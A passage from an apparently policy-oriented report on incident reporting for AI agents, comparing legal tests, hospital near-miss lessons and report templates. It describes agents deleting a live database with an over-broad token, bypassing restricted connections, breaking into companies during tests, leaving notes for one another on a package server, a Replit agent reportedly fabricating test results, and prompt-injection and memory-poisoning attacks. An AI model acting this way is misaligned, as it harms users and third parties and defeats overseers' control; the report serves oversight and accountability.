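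It would be safer to ask companies to report incidents before they establish whether an attack was involved, and to have them state in the report whether they suspect one. There is a good reason to exclude attacks, since an agent that follows a hidden instruction probably needs a different repair from one that goes wrong by itself. But a company often can't tell at first which has happened. An agent that browses the web may read hundreds of pages before it does something strange, and finding a hidden instruction among them means going through the full trace, parts of which another company may hold. If the guidance became a legal duty and still excluded attacks, a company could decide too early (or too conveniently) that an attacker was responsible and report nothing.

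The guidance also sets no minimum severity for reporting a control incident. For now, companies are to set their own criteria and severity scores, and the agencies list severity scoring as future work.

The White House's new Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, said in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. It put a senior Pentagon official, Emil Michael, in charge of designing the process. The announcement does not seem to have created a legal duty, since Fischer and Presta wrote at the end of November that no federal law clearly required companies to report when their agents break out.

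### Five events under each test

The next table applies the tests to three real events and two hypothetical ones, a data leak and a fraud. In the data leak, an office assistant reads an email with hidden instructions and sends a customer's personal data to the attacker. In the fraud, an agent sends fake invoices to small businesses because a user told it to. Several entries are judgement calls, since no court or regulator has ruled on these events.

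| Event | State laws (California, New York, Illinois) | EU Article 55 and the Code | EU Article 73 | Any harm | Control incident (US guidance) | Should change the authorities' view of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database deletion at PocketOS | No: nobody was injured and the loss was far below $1 billion | Doubtful: it would have to be serious harm to property, and the data came back | No: a coding agent is not normally a high-risk system | Yes | Yes, counting implicit limits | A little: Replit's agent had done much the same in 2025 |
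| Hugging Face breach | Probably not | Disputed under the Act; yes under the Code | No: these were models under test | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data leak by prompt injection | No | Possibly, as a breach of data-protection duties or a serious cybersecurity breach | Only if the assistant is a high-risk system | Yes | No: an attacker gave the instruction | Only if the attack is new or beats a trusted defence |
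| 20 visa applications | No | Probably not | No: this was a model under test | Doubtful | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud the user intended | No, short of $1 billion in losses | Only if the harm to property is serious | Only if the agent is a high-risk system | Yes | No: the user gave the instruction | Only if it reveals a new ability or a failed safeguard |

None of the five is clearly covered by the state laws. Fischer and Presta found no agent breakout so far that clearly met the state definition, so this result doesn't depend on which five were chosen.

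Requiring a report for any harm would cover four events. This test is the easiest to apply, since the reporter only has to know that somebody lost something and that an agent was involved. But it would also include every duplicate hotel booking and every lost place on a waitlist, and it would miss the visa applications, which a safety engineer would probably find more interesting than most of the duplicate bookings.

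The control-incident test catches the three events in which an agent went beyond what anyone had asked it to do. In the PocketOS case, it depends on the word "implicit", because the written rules may not have covered the deletion. It misses the leak and the fraud. A government that relied on this test alone would hear little about attacks and misuse, although it might learn of the leak through data-breach laws.

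### Facts that only an investigation can establish

Arnold and Llerena criticize the state laws. They argue that governments want incident reports because companies know things that governments do not. If a company's duty to report begins only after it has established those things, the duty depends on the same information the report is meant to provide.

The paper's example is the deception test, the only part of the state definition that could have applied to the Hugging Face breach. When the paper was written in July, every element of the test was in doubt. OpenAI's agents had got around restrictions and tried to pass an evaluation with stolen information. That might have been deception, or the agents might simply have used every means they could find. Nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. The evaluation was designed to elicit hacking, but not an attack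 on a real company. The hardest element to judge was whether the breach demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, because it had injured nobody and done limited financial damage. A careful lawyer could have spent weeks on these questions and still advised OpenAI that it did not have to report the breach.

Arnold and Llerena add that by the time 50 people have died, the government will know about it anyway. They are right that it would hear of a large blackout, but it might not hear that an AI agent had helped to cause it, and it could learn that from a report. Their criticism is stronger for events with no casualties.

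They would instead require reports of the events most likely to update the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Good candidates are events that are unexpected, indicate advanced abilities in areas such as biology and hacking, or reveal failures of safety and security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but the requirement would no longer depend on either. An agency would refine the list over time and could drop kinds of events once everyone understood them.

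This fits the purpose of reporting better than a casualty count does, but it relies on the people who see an event to recognise what it means. The on-call staff at OpenAI who saw no need to stop the run in June probably wouldn't have reported it to a government either.

A control-incident test, under which developers report when a limit on an agent fails, is easier to apply. The OpenAI team that noticed forbidden internet access in late May could see that a limit had failed without deciding whether the agent was deceptive or might cause a catastrophe. Had a law required a short notice of such events, OpenAI would have had reason to send one about six weeks before the breach, though the government might not have understood it.

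### The case for narrow duties

The arguments for keeping the duty narrow concern cost, the volume of trivial reports and legal certainty.

The burden on companies seems the weakest of these arguments, at least for the state laws. A report under SB 53 needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain statement of what happened and whether the company was using the model internally. IRMI, a risk and insurance publisher, quotes the same four items from the RAISE Act. An engineer could write that in an hour. Deciding whether an event qualifies takes more work, especially if the definition has many contested elements. The burden is a better argument against requiring a full investigation of every event, particularly while staff are still trying to stop the agent. Arnold and Llerena accept this and suggest a simple notice first, with details once the company has dealt with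 the problem. For most events short of an emergency, they would allow periodic reports.

The volume of reports is a more serious worry. Sidhu and colleagues note that automated monitoring already produces so many alerts that checking them is a burden on the companies' own staff. A state office that received all of them would be worse off than one that received none, because the important report would be hard to find among the rest. Sidhu and colleagues also list the boundaries of a single incident as an open problem. About 1,200 OpenAI agents used the July message board, for example, which could count as one incident or 1,200. The Code of Practice partly addresses this by letting a company group similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest. But nobody outside the companies knows how many control incidents a large developer has in a week, so outsiders can only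 guess how many reports to expect.

Companies should be able to tell in advance what they must report, because California can fine them up to $1 million per violation and the EU up to 3% of their yearly sales. The industry has criticised the EU's definition for leaving this unclear, and DLA Piper agrees that many of its terms are vague or undefined. A broad duty to report anything that might change a regulator's mind would be even harder to follow.

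But a narrow rule can also be vague. SB 53 sets very high thresholds but never defines "loss of control" or "deceptive techniques". A rule that required a report whenever an agent reached the internet from an environment meant to be offline would cover far more events, and engineers could apply it without a lawyer. An agency with the power to write rules could compile a list of such clear cases, which would remove much of the uncertainty in the control-incident test and some of the guesswork in Arnold and Llerena's.

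Defenders of narrow duties could also reply that the law could require formal reports only rarely, leaving companies and others to share the remaining safety information informally. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, separates formal reports of qualifying incidents from the continuous exchange of safety information among companies, researchers and governments.

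The record of voluntary disclosure in 2026 is mixed. Anthropic told the government about the visa applications without any apparent legal duty to do so. OpenAI took a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and sent the message to a general public inbox. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. Fischer and Presta report both delays.

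On balance, it seems better to require a short early notice for serious harm and for control incidents on a published list, and a full report only for the worst cases. The list should start small, because a regulator can add to it later more easily than it can read the 10,000 notices a long list might produce.

### EU enforcement in December 2026

The EU is the first to test any of these duties against a real agent incident. OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach, but the Commission confirmed to Euractiv that the company filed no formal report about a May episode involving RubyGems, an online software registry (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, September). Independent researchers had revealed that episode and alleged that OpenAI's agents looked for a security flaw to exploit. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that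 it could not confirm the allegation. OpenAI also had not reported that its agents used a German-language website as an improvised message board. Euractiv suspects that OpenAI is interpreting "serious incident" narrowly, which the wording of the Act allows.

By mid-October the AI Office had sent formal requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations during tests. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, relays a Euronews report that both companies had already volunteered documents, which the AI Office had found insufficient. The Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, did not name the companies but said the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

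The companies' best defence may be that the Act exempts research. Both sets of break-ins happened during tests, and some lawyers argue that this puts them outside the AI Office's authority. People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the exemption would cover some of the most capable models when their developers run them with the fewest safeguards.

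Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the European Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 6 December), although some accounts describe an investigation as already under way.

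## Near misses and what hospitals learned from collecting them

Under the American guidance, AI companies would count near misses, as hospitals already do. Many hospitals set up reporting systems after the US Institute of Medicine published *To Err Is Human*, an influential report on medical mistakes, in 1999. Their experience since then has been fairly discouraging, and it is probably the best available test of whether the effort is worthwhile.

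### What hospital staff leave out

A pile of reports gives no clue to how many events are missing from it. Researchers need a second way of finding the same events, and the usual one is to read patients' medical records. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) describes such a check on a national scale. (The office is the watchdog of the US Department of Health and Human Services, or HHS.)

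The office took a random sample of 780 patients on Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans, who had left hospital in October 2008. Coders and nurses screened the records, then physicians read the 420 cases that looked suspicious and found 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. The office asked each hospital whether its reporting system contained the event. Hospitals answered for 293 events, and their systems contained 40 of them, or 14%.

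Staff were no better at reporting serious events. They had reported only 2 of the 18 that killed or permanently disabled a patient, and the unreported ones included four deaths from bleeding caused by blood thinners. Yet they had reported every fall, compared with only 1 of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. A fall happens at one moment in front of people who know there is a form for it, whereas an infection develops over days and people may never think of it as an event.

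Hospital administrators gave a similar explanation. They thought staff had not considered 62% of all the events reportable, often because nobody had made a visible error or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were events of a kind staff usually reported but this time did not. None of the 34 hospitals where the office interviewed administrators kept a list of events that staff had to report. The true capture rate may be somewhat above 14%, since the office asked for reports two years after the events and some hospitals may have lost them or preferred not to hand them over.

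*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) reported a more extreme result. With the Global Trigger Tool, reviewers scan records for triggers, such as an order to stop a drug, an abnormal laboratory result or a dose of an antidote, and investigate further only where they find one. A physician confirms each event. The researchers applied the tool to 795 records from three American hospitals and compared the results with staff reports and with the Patient Safety Indicators, an automated search of the codes that hospitals assign when patients leave. At one hospital they also checked all three methods against a complete review of the patients' information.

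| Method | Harmful events found, out of 393 | Share of harmed patients identified at one hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 354 | 94.9% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 35 | 5.8% |
| Staff reports | 4 | 0% |

Several members of the team worked for the institute that developed the tool, which is reason for some caution. The team also counted any harm from care, preventable or not, while staff mostly think reports are for mistakes. Still, the team had picked these hospitals for their well-established safety programmes, so neglect is unlikely to explain why there were only four reports.

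Hospitals looked better in the HHS Office of Inspector General's follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, which examined harm to patients discharged in October 2018. They had captured 94 of 266 events and missed 49%, and it was unclear whether they had captured the rest, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. But this count included events found through surveillance as well as incident reports. Record reviews flagged 54% of the captured events and real-time monitoring flagged 40%, so the improvement doesn't show that staff had become better at reporting.

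All of these studies measured harm. Unreported near misses are harder to count because medical records seldom mention them. *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety?* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) describes an Australian intensive care unit where staff reported near misses but a review of the charts found none. A nurse quoted in *Fix and forget or fix and report*, an interview study, gave the example of picking up the wrong bag of fluid, noticing, and putting it back. Staff are supposed to report this, but the nurse said they "would drown in paperwork" if they did.

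An agent that starts to do the wrong thing and stops usually leaves a record in its trace. Reviewers who read traces the way Classen's reviewers read charts could therefore measure how many near misses a company's reports leave out. Hospitals have rarely managed to measure this.

### Whether reporting made patients safer

A reporting system can miss most events and still be useful if people fix the problems it reveals. Stavropoulou and colleagues searched studies published between 1999 and early 2014 and found 35 on the effects of reporting systems. Of these, 33 described some correction to a procedure or technique. One hospital began having two people check each dispensed drug, and its medication errors fell from 9.8 to 6 a year. A radiotherapy department hid the treatment fields a patient did not need, and afterwards nobody reported a treatment given out of sequence.

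Much less is known about whether patients came to less harm. Of 12 studies in which hospitals responded to reports with training, only one found a direct effect on errors. Death rates, adjusted for severity, fell by 26% at an American hospital group, but it was running other safety programmes at the same time. Some of the successes were also measured by the number of reports. A secure hospital in Wales changed its staffing after studying when violence occurred, and reports of violence and self-harm then fell over two years. There could have been fewer incidents, or staff could have grown tired of reporting them.

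The review found better results where people had agreed on what to report. Britain's blood transfusion scheme, for instance, lists the events that hospitals should report and some that they should not. Systems also seemed to work better when the clinical team that had the problem, rather than a central office, ran them.

There is less evidence on near misses alone. For *Improving Patient Safety by Learning from Near Misses*, Woodier (2023) reviewed 125 articles on healthcare and 108 on other industries, and interviewed safety staff in the English health service and in aviation, shipping, rail and nuclear power. Woodier found no evidence that learning from near misses had made patients safer, and only limited evidence that it had improved safety in the other industries, which are the usual models for hospitals.

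This doesn't prove that near misses are useless, because severe harm is rare in any one hospital and has many causes, so a study would have to be very large to detect the effect of a reporting programme. But the programmes are expensive. One estimate cited by Stavropoulou and colleagues put the cost of the English system at the equivalent of 1,184 health service employees filling in incident forms full-time. After two decades, its supporters should be able to show more benefit.

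In *The problem with incident reporting*, Macrae (2015) offers a convincing explanation. Healthcare borrowed the idea from aviation and other industries, whose near-miss systems Barach and Small had held up as a model for medicine in 2000, but it copied the forms and databases without the investigators. Airline investigators use a report, which is brief and often inaccurate, as a prompt to look into a problem, and they worry about receiving too many. Hospitals treated reports as data to collect, and collected a great many. Falls made up about a fifth of the 1.7 million reports in England's national database, and another report of an ordinary fall adds little to what a hospital already knows.

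The figures on follow-up support Macrae. In the 2012 review, hospitals investigated 28 of the 40 events that staff had reported and changed a policy after 5. In the 2025 follow-up, they investigated 17 of the 48 captured events for which there was enough information, and 11 led to improvements. *Handling Features of Patient Safety Incident Reporting Software* cites an earlier study in which only 3% of processed reports came with written advice on preventing a repeat.

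Researchers who had analysed more than 50,000 reports from primary care in England and Wales were less pessimistic. In *Opportunities for incident reporting*, a reply to Macrae, they agreed that simply gathering more reports was not desirable, but they saw value in targeting particular disciplines. England has since set up an independent body to investigate patient safety incidents and replaced its national database with a service called Learn from Patient Safety Events (LFPSE). If Macrae is right, the investigative body will matter more than the new database.

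### The assumption that near misses and harms share causes

The case for collecting near misses usually rests on the common-cause hypothesis, which holds that near misses and harmful events come from the same problems and differ mainly in luck. If so, a hospital can prevent deaths by studying near misses.

People often combine this with a claim about how much more common near misses are than harmful events. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed in 1931 that for every accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. The same figure appears in Wei and Heim, who cite an estimate that near misses in healthcare are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. They suggest that near misses may be similarly valuable for AI if the proportions are similar.

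Hospital data do not support a fixed ratio. Heinrich's numbers imply 29 lesser harms for each serious one, but the Inspector General's physicians found 174 temporary harms and 128 serious ones, a ratio of less than two to one. In a hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported incidents caused no harm, or between four and five harmless reports for each harmful one. These studies defined their categories differently, and one counted reports instead of events, but any such ratio depends on who is looking and what they count. The 300 is therefore not a sound basis for predicting how many agent near misses there will be, or how many disasters a company would avoid by reducing them.

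The claim about causes could be true even if the claim about numbers is not. It seems to hold for some events but not others, and blood transfusion is a good case for it. *Moments that matter*, an article from the International Society of Blood Transfusion, advises hospitals to take two samples at different times, preferably with different staff, before matching blood to a patient. If a nurse labels the first tube with the wrong patient's name and the second sample gives a different blood group, the laboratory stops and the hospital has had a near miss. If both samples carry the same mistake, the labelling error that would have been a near miss could lead to a fatal transfusion.

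Evidence from a busier setting is harder to interpret. *Near miss events detected using the emergency department trigger tool* (2023) found near misses among 22.7% of the sample and linked them to a higher risk of harm. Most involved delays from crowding, which could plausibly cause both near misses and harm. The link may also partly reflect how ill patients were and how long they stayed, since a very sick patient who waits ten hours has more time for either to happen.

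Woodier concludes that nobody has validated the hypothesis for different kinds of patient safety events, and doubts that it suits complex modern systems, where harm can arise from several factors without an obvious warning. Autonomous AI agents are also systems of this kind.

Some agent near misses resemble the mislabelled tube. If the token that Cursor's agent found at PocketOS had expired, the agent would have made the same decision and Railway would have returned an error worth reporting. Likewise, OpenAI's agents were leaving one another messages on the package server two months before the Hugging Face breach. But a coding agent may also mistype a file name hundreds of times a day, get an error each time and try again. A company could eliminate all those slips without making the agent less likely to look for passwords.

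A sensible test of a near miss is to ask what would have happened if one safeguard had been missing or one piece of luck had gone the other way. If the answer is serious harm, the near miss probably shares most of its causes with a disaster. If three or four other things would also have had to go wrong, we can learn much less from it about disasters.

### Why a safer hospital may report more

A hospital with more incident reports can be safer than one with fewer, because the number of reports depends on both how many events occur and what share of them staff report. Suppose two hospitals are the same size. One has 1,000 harmful events a year and its staff report 14% of them, which gives 140 reports. The other has 500 events and its staff report 40%, which gives 200.

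The second factor varies so much that it can easily outweigh the first. According to Macrae, higher overall reporting reflects a better safety culture, and drawing attention to a problem makes people notice and report it more. A fall in reports might mean the problem has gone away or staff have got used to it. Administrators told the Inspector General much the same thing. As'ad (2026), in *Near Miss Reporting and Organizational Learning in Health Care*, adds that near-miss counts also vary with the number of patients. *What to do with healthcare incident reporting systems* (2013) concludes that reports cannot be used to measure error rates, compare organisations or track change over time.

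Rewarding hospitals for volume would also be a mistake. Macrae points out that repeated reports of the same event suggest a good reporting culture but a poor learning culture. *Resilience vs. vulnerability* (Jung, 2021), a study of radiotherapy staff, found that the closer a near miss had come to harm, the more reporting it depended on psychological safety, the feeling that one can speak up without suffering for it. A hospital where staff are afraid might therefore file many reports of trivial near misses and few of alarming ones, and its total would still look healthy.

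For the same reasons, a public ranking of AI companies by number of incidents would mostly punish the ones that look hardest for them. Automatic logging would only partly help, because the count would no longer depend on people's willingness to report but would still depend on how many tasks the agents ran and how strict the checks were. A travel company could halve its count by raising the spending cap. Counts are more informative within one company, where engineers can keep the check and the mix of tasks constant and divide by the number of runs. Even then, a new model may trigger the check more often because it attempts harder tasks.

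### Choosing which near misses to collect from agents

Hospitals have experimented with automatic capture too. *Innovative Technology System to Prevent Wrong Site Surgery and Capture Near Misses* describes a device that can signal "No Go" before an operation and records each signal without anyone filling out a form. It signaled "No Go" in 17 of 487 procedures. Operations on the wrong part of the body are so rare that a hospital might wait years to learn from one. Without the device, staff might still have caught these 17 problems but told no one.

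Scaffolding can also automatically log each command it blocks. This solves the problem of the nurse who has no time to write a report, but the log contains only what the checks were designed to catch. The Patient Safety Indicators were also automatic, and they missed about 94% of harmed patients at the hospital where Classen and colleagues tested them fully. At PocketOS, no check stopped the deletion, so a log of blocked actions would not have included it.

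The other problem is volume. Suppose the travel company's agent makes 100,000 bookings a month, with 30 commands for each, and the checks block one command in a thousand. That is 3,000 blocked commands a month. Reviewing them at ten minutes each would take 500 hours, or about three people working full time. Most of the blocked commands would be attempts to book a hotel slightly over budget.

The company could read a random sample of 100 instead. If 5 of them were worrying, it could estimate that about 5% of all blocked commands were, although the true figure might be anywhere from 2% to 11%. That is good enough to see whether a common problem is getting much worse, but not to detect rare ones. If only 3 of the 3,000 blocked commands were dangerous, the sample would miss all three about 90% of the time.

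So a company needs to list the kinds of near miss that somebody will always read, and sample the rest. It has to write the list in advance because people disagree about what a near miss is. *Updating Eindhoven* (Woodier, Burnett and Sampson, 2024) found no clear agreement on its features among health professionals, regulators and people from other high-risk industries. The American definition of a control near miss depends on a risk being "reasonably foreseeable", which leaves much to the judgment of whoever is on duty.

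The table suggests a division. It leaves out control incidents.

| What to do | Which near misses | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Report each one outside the company | Serious harm that luck, an outsider or the last remaining safeguard prevented; failed attempts to disable monitoring or use a stranger's login | A hosting service refuses to delete a live database only because the agent's token has expired |
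| Log them all, read a random sample and track the rate | Actions that a routine check blocked, with other safeguards behind it | A booking above the spending cap, which the user would also have had to approve |
| Keep inside the company | Slips that could hardly have hurt anyone; repeats of a known fault that the company can fix alone | A mistyped file name; the same calendar error for the fortieth time |

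The first row should be short. A government office that received every blocked booking would soon accumulate a mass of similar reports, as England's national database did with falls. Most near misses are also most useful to the engineers who can change the agent, which fits the finding that hospital systems worked best when clinical teams ran them. An important exception is a fault in a model or tool that other companies use, because those companies may soon have the same near miss or something worse.

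It is less clear whether reporting should be compulsory for the first row. Wei and Heim note that near-miss systems tend to be voluntary, and that researchers agree people who report their own near misses should not face punishment. But a voluntary system may collect few reports. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* found that, of the 94 events hospitals had captured, they were required to report 15 to outside authorities and reported 5. They voluntarily reported 7 of the other 79. The requirement seems to have increased reporting, although the numbers are small and the events it covered may have been more serious. It would be reasonable to start with voluntary reporting of near misses, then make it compulsory for a few kinds once companies have shown that they can identify them consistently.

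Companies should also sample whole runs in which no check blocked anything. The Global Trigger Tool is most useful as a model here. Software can search a random set of traces for triggers, such as a deletion, a login from outside the task or repeated attempts after a refusal, and a person can read the few traces that contain one. The person should also read some traces without triggers, to find out what the triggers miss.

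No list will be complete, and Macrae recommends keeping a category for anything else that seems relevant to safety. Agent developers will probably need this category more than hospitals do. In April 2026, for example, few people would have thought to list agents leaving notes for one another on a package server.

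## What a report should contain and what evidence to keep

Aviation investigators can start from a brief and partly wrong report because they can collect evidence from the aircraft's recorders and maintenance files. After an agent incident, one company may have already deleted its logs, and others may have no obligation to share theirs. A reporting system for agents therefore has to specify what evidence companies must keep as well as what they must report.

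### Records that reveal each kind of cause

Ezell and colleagues start with the causes an investigator might look for and work back to the records that would reveal them. They borrow from human-factors research, which aviation investigators use to trace an accident from a pilot's mistake back to supervision and management. They sort the causes of agent incidents into three types:

- System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next, such as its training data, the feedback it received in training, the system prompt and the scaffolding.
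- Contextual factors belong to the particular job. The request may be ambiguous, a web page may contain false information or a prompt injection, or a tool may be broken or give the agent more access than it needs.
- Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent handled the job. It may overlook something, misinterpret it, choose a bad plan or carry out a good plan badly.

The word "cognitive" describes faults that people can observe in an agent's behaviour. Ezell and colleagues don't assume that agents think as humans do.

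At PocketOS, the agent apparently assumed that the deletion would affect only the test copy, which was a cognitive error. The over-broad token was a contextual factor, and the lack of any check on the command was a system factor. The types can overlap, and the paper recommends putting each factor under whichever type best helps people find a fix.

The table condenses the paper's list of records and the causes each can reveal.

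| Record | System factors | Contextual factors | Cognitive errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Yes | No | No |
| User's request, web pages and other outside material | No | Yes | No |
| Logs from the parts of the scaffolding | Yes | No | No |
| Model's reasoning text, replies and actions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Times, session identifiers and similar details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Technical documents, change logs and code | Yes | No | No |
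| Exact version and settings, and access to the system for a rerun | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tool's version, permissions, state and errors | No | Yes | No |

Some of the "no" entries are too strict. Ezell and colleagues themselves list a conflict between the system prompt and the user's request as a contextual factor, and an investigator can't spot one without reading the system prompt. An investigator also can't tell that an agent misread a request without seeing the request. The table is more useful as a guide to which record to open first.

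It also shows how much depends on the trace, which holds the main evidence of cognitive errors.

### Memory, autonomy and identity

Ezell and colleagues say little about agents that keep memories or work in teams. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (*Beyond Predictable Paths*, 2026) drew on 23 experts from companies and universities to work out what a report would need when somebody attacks an agent. They think their description of the agent could also be used for incidents without an attacker, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

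The clearest addition is a record of the agent's memory, because some agents keep notes between tasks and an attacker can plant an instruction in those notes that takes effect much later. Suppose a hotel's website gets the booking agent to note in March that the consultant always prefers that hotel. The trace of a strange booking in June would show the agent reading the note, but not where the note came from. The scheme therefore includes everything the agent reads from memory, every change it makes there, and the source and version of any outside data.

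A report should record both how much autonomy the agent was designed to have and how much it had during the incident. A travel company may design its agent to ask before every payment, but the agent stops asking once a user ticks "always allow". The report should also list the tools the agent could access and the tools it used, because agents normally use only some of the tools available to them.

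The list of tools an agent was supposed to have can also omit tools it could use. According to Abdelwahab, Railway offered a connection made for AI tools, with short-lived logins and a fixed set of commands. Cursor's agent bypassed it by using a command line and a token to reach Railway's general API. An agent with a command line and internet access can use almost any online service as a tool.

A user may give a task to one agent, which passes part of it to a second agent that calls a tool. Pustozerova and colleagues would record this chain and the identity behind each tool call. An agent may act through its user's account, with all the user's permissions, or through its own account. Investigators need to know which account it used so they can tell whether somebody granted too much access or the agent got around a limit.

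The scheme also lists the authentication tokens the agent used. Anyone who read a report containing a working token could repeat the damage, so the entry should identify the token by a serial number or its last few characters. Crane replaced the token with a placeholder when publishing the command that deleted PocketOS's data.

The last major addition is the messages agents send one another. A group of agents can cause harm together even when each one works as its makers expected, and the messages may be the only evidence of how it happened. This field should cover any shared file or service where agents can leave text for each other. OpenAI's agents, for example, left their notes on a package server that nobody had designed as a channel, so a log of official channels would not have included them.

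Pustozerova and colleagues call their scheme preliminary and leave open which of its 17 elements should be compulsory. Several elements, such as all the reasoning text from a long task, are too large for a form and make more sense as evidence that a company keeps and an investigator can request.

### Two general templates

Both of these schemes focus on the agent and include little about the harm. General forms for AI incidents cover harm better. *AI Incidents* (Dixon and Frase, 2025), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), proposes nine components for mandatory reports. It bases them on twelve databases and documents about AI harm, and on reporting in transport, healthcare and cybersecurity.

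Severity alone has seven elements, including how long the harm lasted, how many people it affected and whether anyone can put it right. Another field records whether the people affected were users of the AI system. This matters because agents can easily harm people who aren't using them, like the member who lost a place on a waitlist.

The technical fields are weaker. Dixon and Frase would require model cards and datasheets, which describe a model and its training data in general terms. These would have revealed nothing about the token at PocketOS. The proposed components have no separate field for the trace, the tools or the agent's permissions. They do include an ethical impact assessment, which would probably take a lot of work and rarely help anyone find the fault.

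The template by Sidhu and colleagues is better suited to an investigation that is still under way. Reporters mark each report as initial, follow-up or final, and a shared identifier links the reports. They mark dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown. They describe what the system did separately from what they think caused it, and they can repeat the section on the AI system if several systems contributed.

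Sidhu and colleagues also compared other bodies' reporting forms. The European Commission's form identifies a product by details such as serial or batch number and software version, while the OECD's framework covers the system's autonomy and its interactions with other systems. The OECD's approach fits agents better, since a serial number doesn't help much when the deployer can quickly rewrite the system prompt.

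Their own template makes the model's name and version compulsory, with no option for "unknown". Hugging Face could not have completed it in July, because it did not know whose agents had broken in. The template also has only one end date, defined as when the system returned to normal. At PocketOS, that might mean Friday, when the agent finished the deletion; Sunday, when Railway restored the data; or some days later, when Railway changed its API. A form should have separate dates for the end of the agent's actions, the end of the harm and the repair.

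### A first notice that takes minutes

It would be unreasonable to expect all this information on the first day. The fields fit into three tiers: a first notice, a full report, and evidence that companies keep for investigators.

Anyone who spots the event should be able to send the first notice, whether they are a user, a victim, a deployer or the owner of a tool. The notice should help people stop the harm and save the evidence. The right-hand column shows what PocketOS could have written on the Friday afternoon.

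| Field | PocketOS |
|---|---|
| What happened, in a sentence or two | A coding agent deleted our live database at Railway |
| When it happened and when someone noticed | 24 April, afternoon, for both (known) |
| Agent and model | Cursor with Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Whether the agent is still acting | Unknown |
| Who has suffered harm or soon may | PocketOS and the car rental firms that use it; number of firms not given |
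| Whether anyone can undo the harm, and the source of that answer | Unknown; we have contacted Railway |
| Accounts and logins the agent used, and whether the owner has cancelled them | A Railway token; cancellation not stated |
| Whether the reporter suspects an attack | No sign of one |
| Who else holds records, and whether the reporter has asked them to keep them | Cursor, Anthropic and Railway; not yet asked |

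Every field should accept "unknown". Reporters also shouldn't record an agent's statements as facts. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the Replit data manually after the agent had ruled out a rollback. According to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr* page, the agent reportedly also fabricated test results.

The last row is the most unusual and probably the most valuable. A prompt request to a supplier might stop its automatic deletion, which a report to the authorities doesn't do. Crane contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, and a standard form could have made writing to Cursor and Anthropic just as natural.

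Members of the public may need an even shorter version. Dixon and Frase suggest limiting it to essentials such as a description of the incident, the AI system and the circumstances.

### A full report from several companies

The full report should follow once the problem is contained. No single company can complete it, so each should fill in the parts it knows under a shared incident identifier. The template by Sidhu and colleagues uses such an identifier to link a series of reports over time, and it could also link reports from different companies.

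The next table shows how much of the PocketOS report an outsider can fill in from public sources.

| Field | Best source | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|
| Request | User | A routine task in the test environment; exact wording not public |
| Sequence of events | Deployer and tool owner | Login details did not match; the agent found a token and sent one deletion command |
| Model version and settings | Developer and deployer | Claude Opus 4.6; settings not public |
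| Scaffolding version and active checks | Deployer | Cursor advertises guardrails; which ones were on is not public |
| Autonomy, designed and actual | Deployer and user | Designed: not public. Actual: by Crane's account, the agent chose the deletion entirely by itself |
| Tools, available and used | Deployer and tool owner | Available: a command line, others not public. Used: Railway's API |
| Identity and permissions | Tool owner | An account-wide token that PocketOS had created to manage web domains |
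| Delegation and other agents | Deployer | PocketOS to Cursor's agent; no other agents reported |
| Memory and outside material | Deployer | The file containing the token; memory not public |
| Harm and recovery | Victim and tool owner | Rental firms lost access to three months of bookings; Railway restored the data on Sunday |
| Suspected contributing factors | Everyone | Cursor's and Railway's safeguards (Crane); the token and the agent's misreading of its task (Abdelwahab) |
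| Response | Everyone | Railway added a 48-hour delay to deletions through its API |

Most of the gaps are in the deployer's rows. Railway and PocketOS each published an account within days, and a report from Cursor could have filled four or five of the remaining gaps.

The harm field needs updating even after a recovery. When Crane wrote, newer customers were in PocketOS's payment system but missing from the restored database, so PocketOS was billing people who no longer had accounts. Crane expected the clean-up to take weeks. Railway's later recovery may have shortened it, but confirming that would require a follow-up report.

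### Evidence to keep for investigators

Companies should keep the third tier of information and hand it over only if an investigator asks. Similarly, Ezell and colleagues would include a redacted log, the exact model version and basic facts about each tool in the report, and have developers and deployers keep the complete logs and the details of each interaction.

| Evidence | Holder in the PocketOS case | Published so far |
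|---|---|---|
| Full trace, including reasoning text | Cursor; Anthropic, if it kept a copy | One command, and an explanation the agent wrote afterwards |
| System prompt and project rules | Cursor and PocketOS | A few lines |
| Scaffolding code, and logs from its checks | Cursor | Nothing |
| Model's change logs and training documents | Anthropic | General documents only |
| Requests the tool received, and its state before and after | Railway | A summary |
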